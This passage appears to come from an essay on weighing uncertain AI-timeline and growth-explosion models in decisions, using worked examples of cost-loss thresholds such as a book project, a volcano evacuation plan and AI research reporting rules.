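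Waiting can be irreversible too, because nobody can recover the lost years. Delaney thinks people can generally switch from work aimed at early AGI to work aimed at later AGI more easily than the reverse, since they will have time to adjust if AGI comes late. A reader commenting on *Broad Timelines* similarly expects most work aimed at early AGI to remain useful if AGI comes later. But Delaney notes that some long projects, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end. Someone who always prepares for the earliest date may never start them.

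Ord gives his own decision to write a book as an example. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI before then. If the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. Even if a model persuaded him to double the chance to 40 per cent, the book would keep 60 per cent of its value, and would still be the better choice if it had looked at least 1.7 times as good as a quicker project before any discount for AI.

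### Small precautions and large commitments

A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. Ord imagines a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider it credible that it won't erupt. Suppose an evacuation plan costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of losses, while moving the town costs $300 million and would prevent $500 million. A 20 per cent chance of an eruption justifies the plan, which requires a probability above 1 per cent, but not the move, which requires one above 60 per cent.

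Now suppose the 20 per cent comes from a toy model and the other evidence suggests half a per cent. Giving the model a weight of about 0.03 is enough to justify the evacuation plan, but even full weight wouldn't justify moving the town, because 20 per cent is too low for that. People who disagree by a factor of ten about how much weight the model deserves could still agree to write the plan.

The growth-explosion models can likewise give a government some reason to require AI companies to report how fast their research is speeding up. Reporting is a small burden compared with what early warning might be worth, and the government can repeal the rule. A years-long ban on automated research would give up far more, so justifying it requires a higher probability of a dangerous acceleration, as well as evidence that the ban would work. Even the reporting rule has a drawback, because staff who prepare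 reports could be doing safety work.

### When the stakes are enormous

Thresholds seem to let anyone win an argument by inventing a larger disaster. If F returned 3 million units instead of 10, a probability of about one in a million would be enough to choose it, and the weight given to the model would hardly matter. Shrinking the estimate towards a prior prevents this if the estimate's uncertainty grows in proportion to its size.

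In practice, F's return depends on how much a dollar reduces the risk as well as how bad the disaster would be. Suppose preventing a catastrophe is worth a billion units. If a dollar reduces its probability by one in 100 million, the dollar is worth 10 units. If the reduction is only one in 10 billion, the dollar is worth 0.1 units, and S is better even if the danger is certain to arise. A growth model might deserve some weight on whether AI research will accelerate, but it contains no evidence about how much the money would reduce the risk.

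Spending can also make a disaster more likely, and higher stakes magnify that harm as much as the benefit. A forecast of very fast progress might persuade one government to slow down and another to race. Suppose a campaign has a 3 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of causing one. The net reduction in risk is 1 percentage point, and a small error in either estimate could turn it into an increase. Knowing how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't help us check either estimate.

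Some models' conclusions depend heavily on values. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that its results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. At a level of risk aversion the paper describes as realistic, a planner would avoid developing transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. Someone could reasonably adopt that attitude to risk, but the result isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, and calling it a forecast would hide the value judgement.

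Funders can also limit how long a speculative model influences them. They might pay for a year of preparation and agree to continue only if a sign the model predicted has appeared by then. This works badly if the danger could arrive without warning. It also works badly if a modeller can always explain why the sign is late, so both sides need to agree on the sign in advance. The objection to acting on tiny probabilities, such as one in a million, does not apply to a probability of 5 or 20 per cent, and people buy insurance against events much less likely than that.
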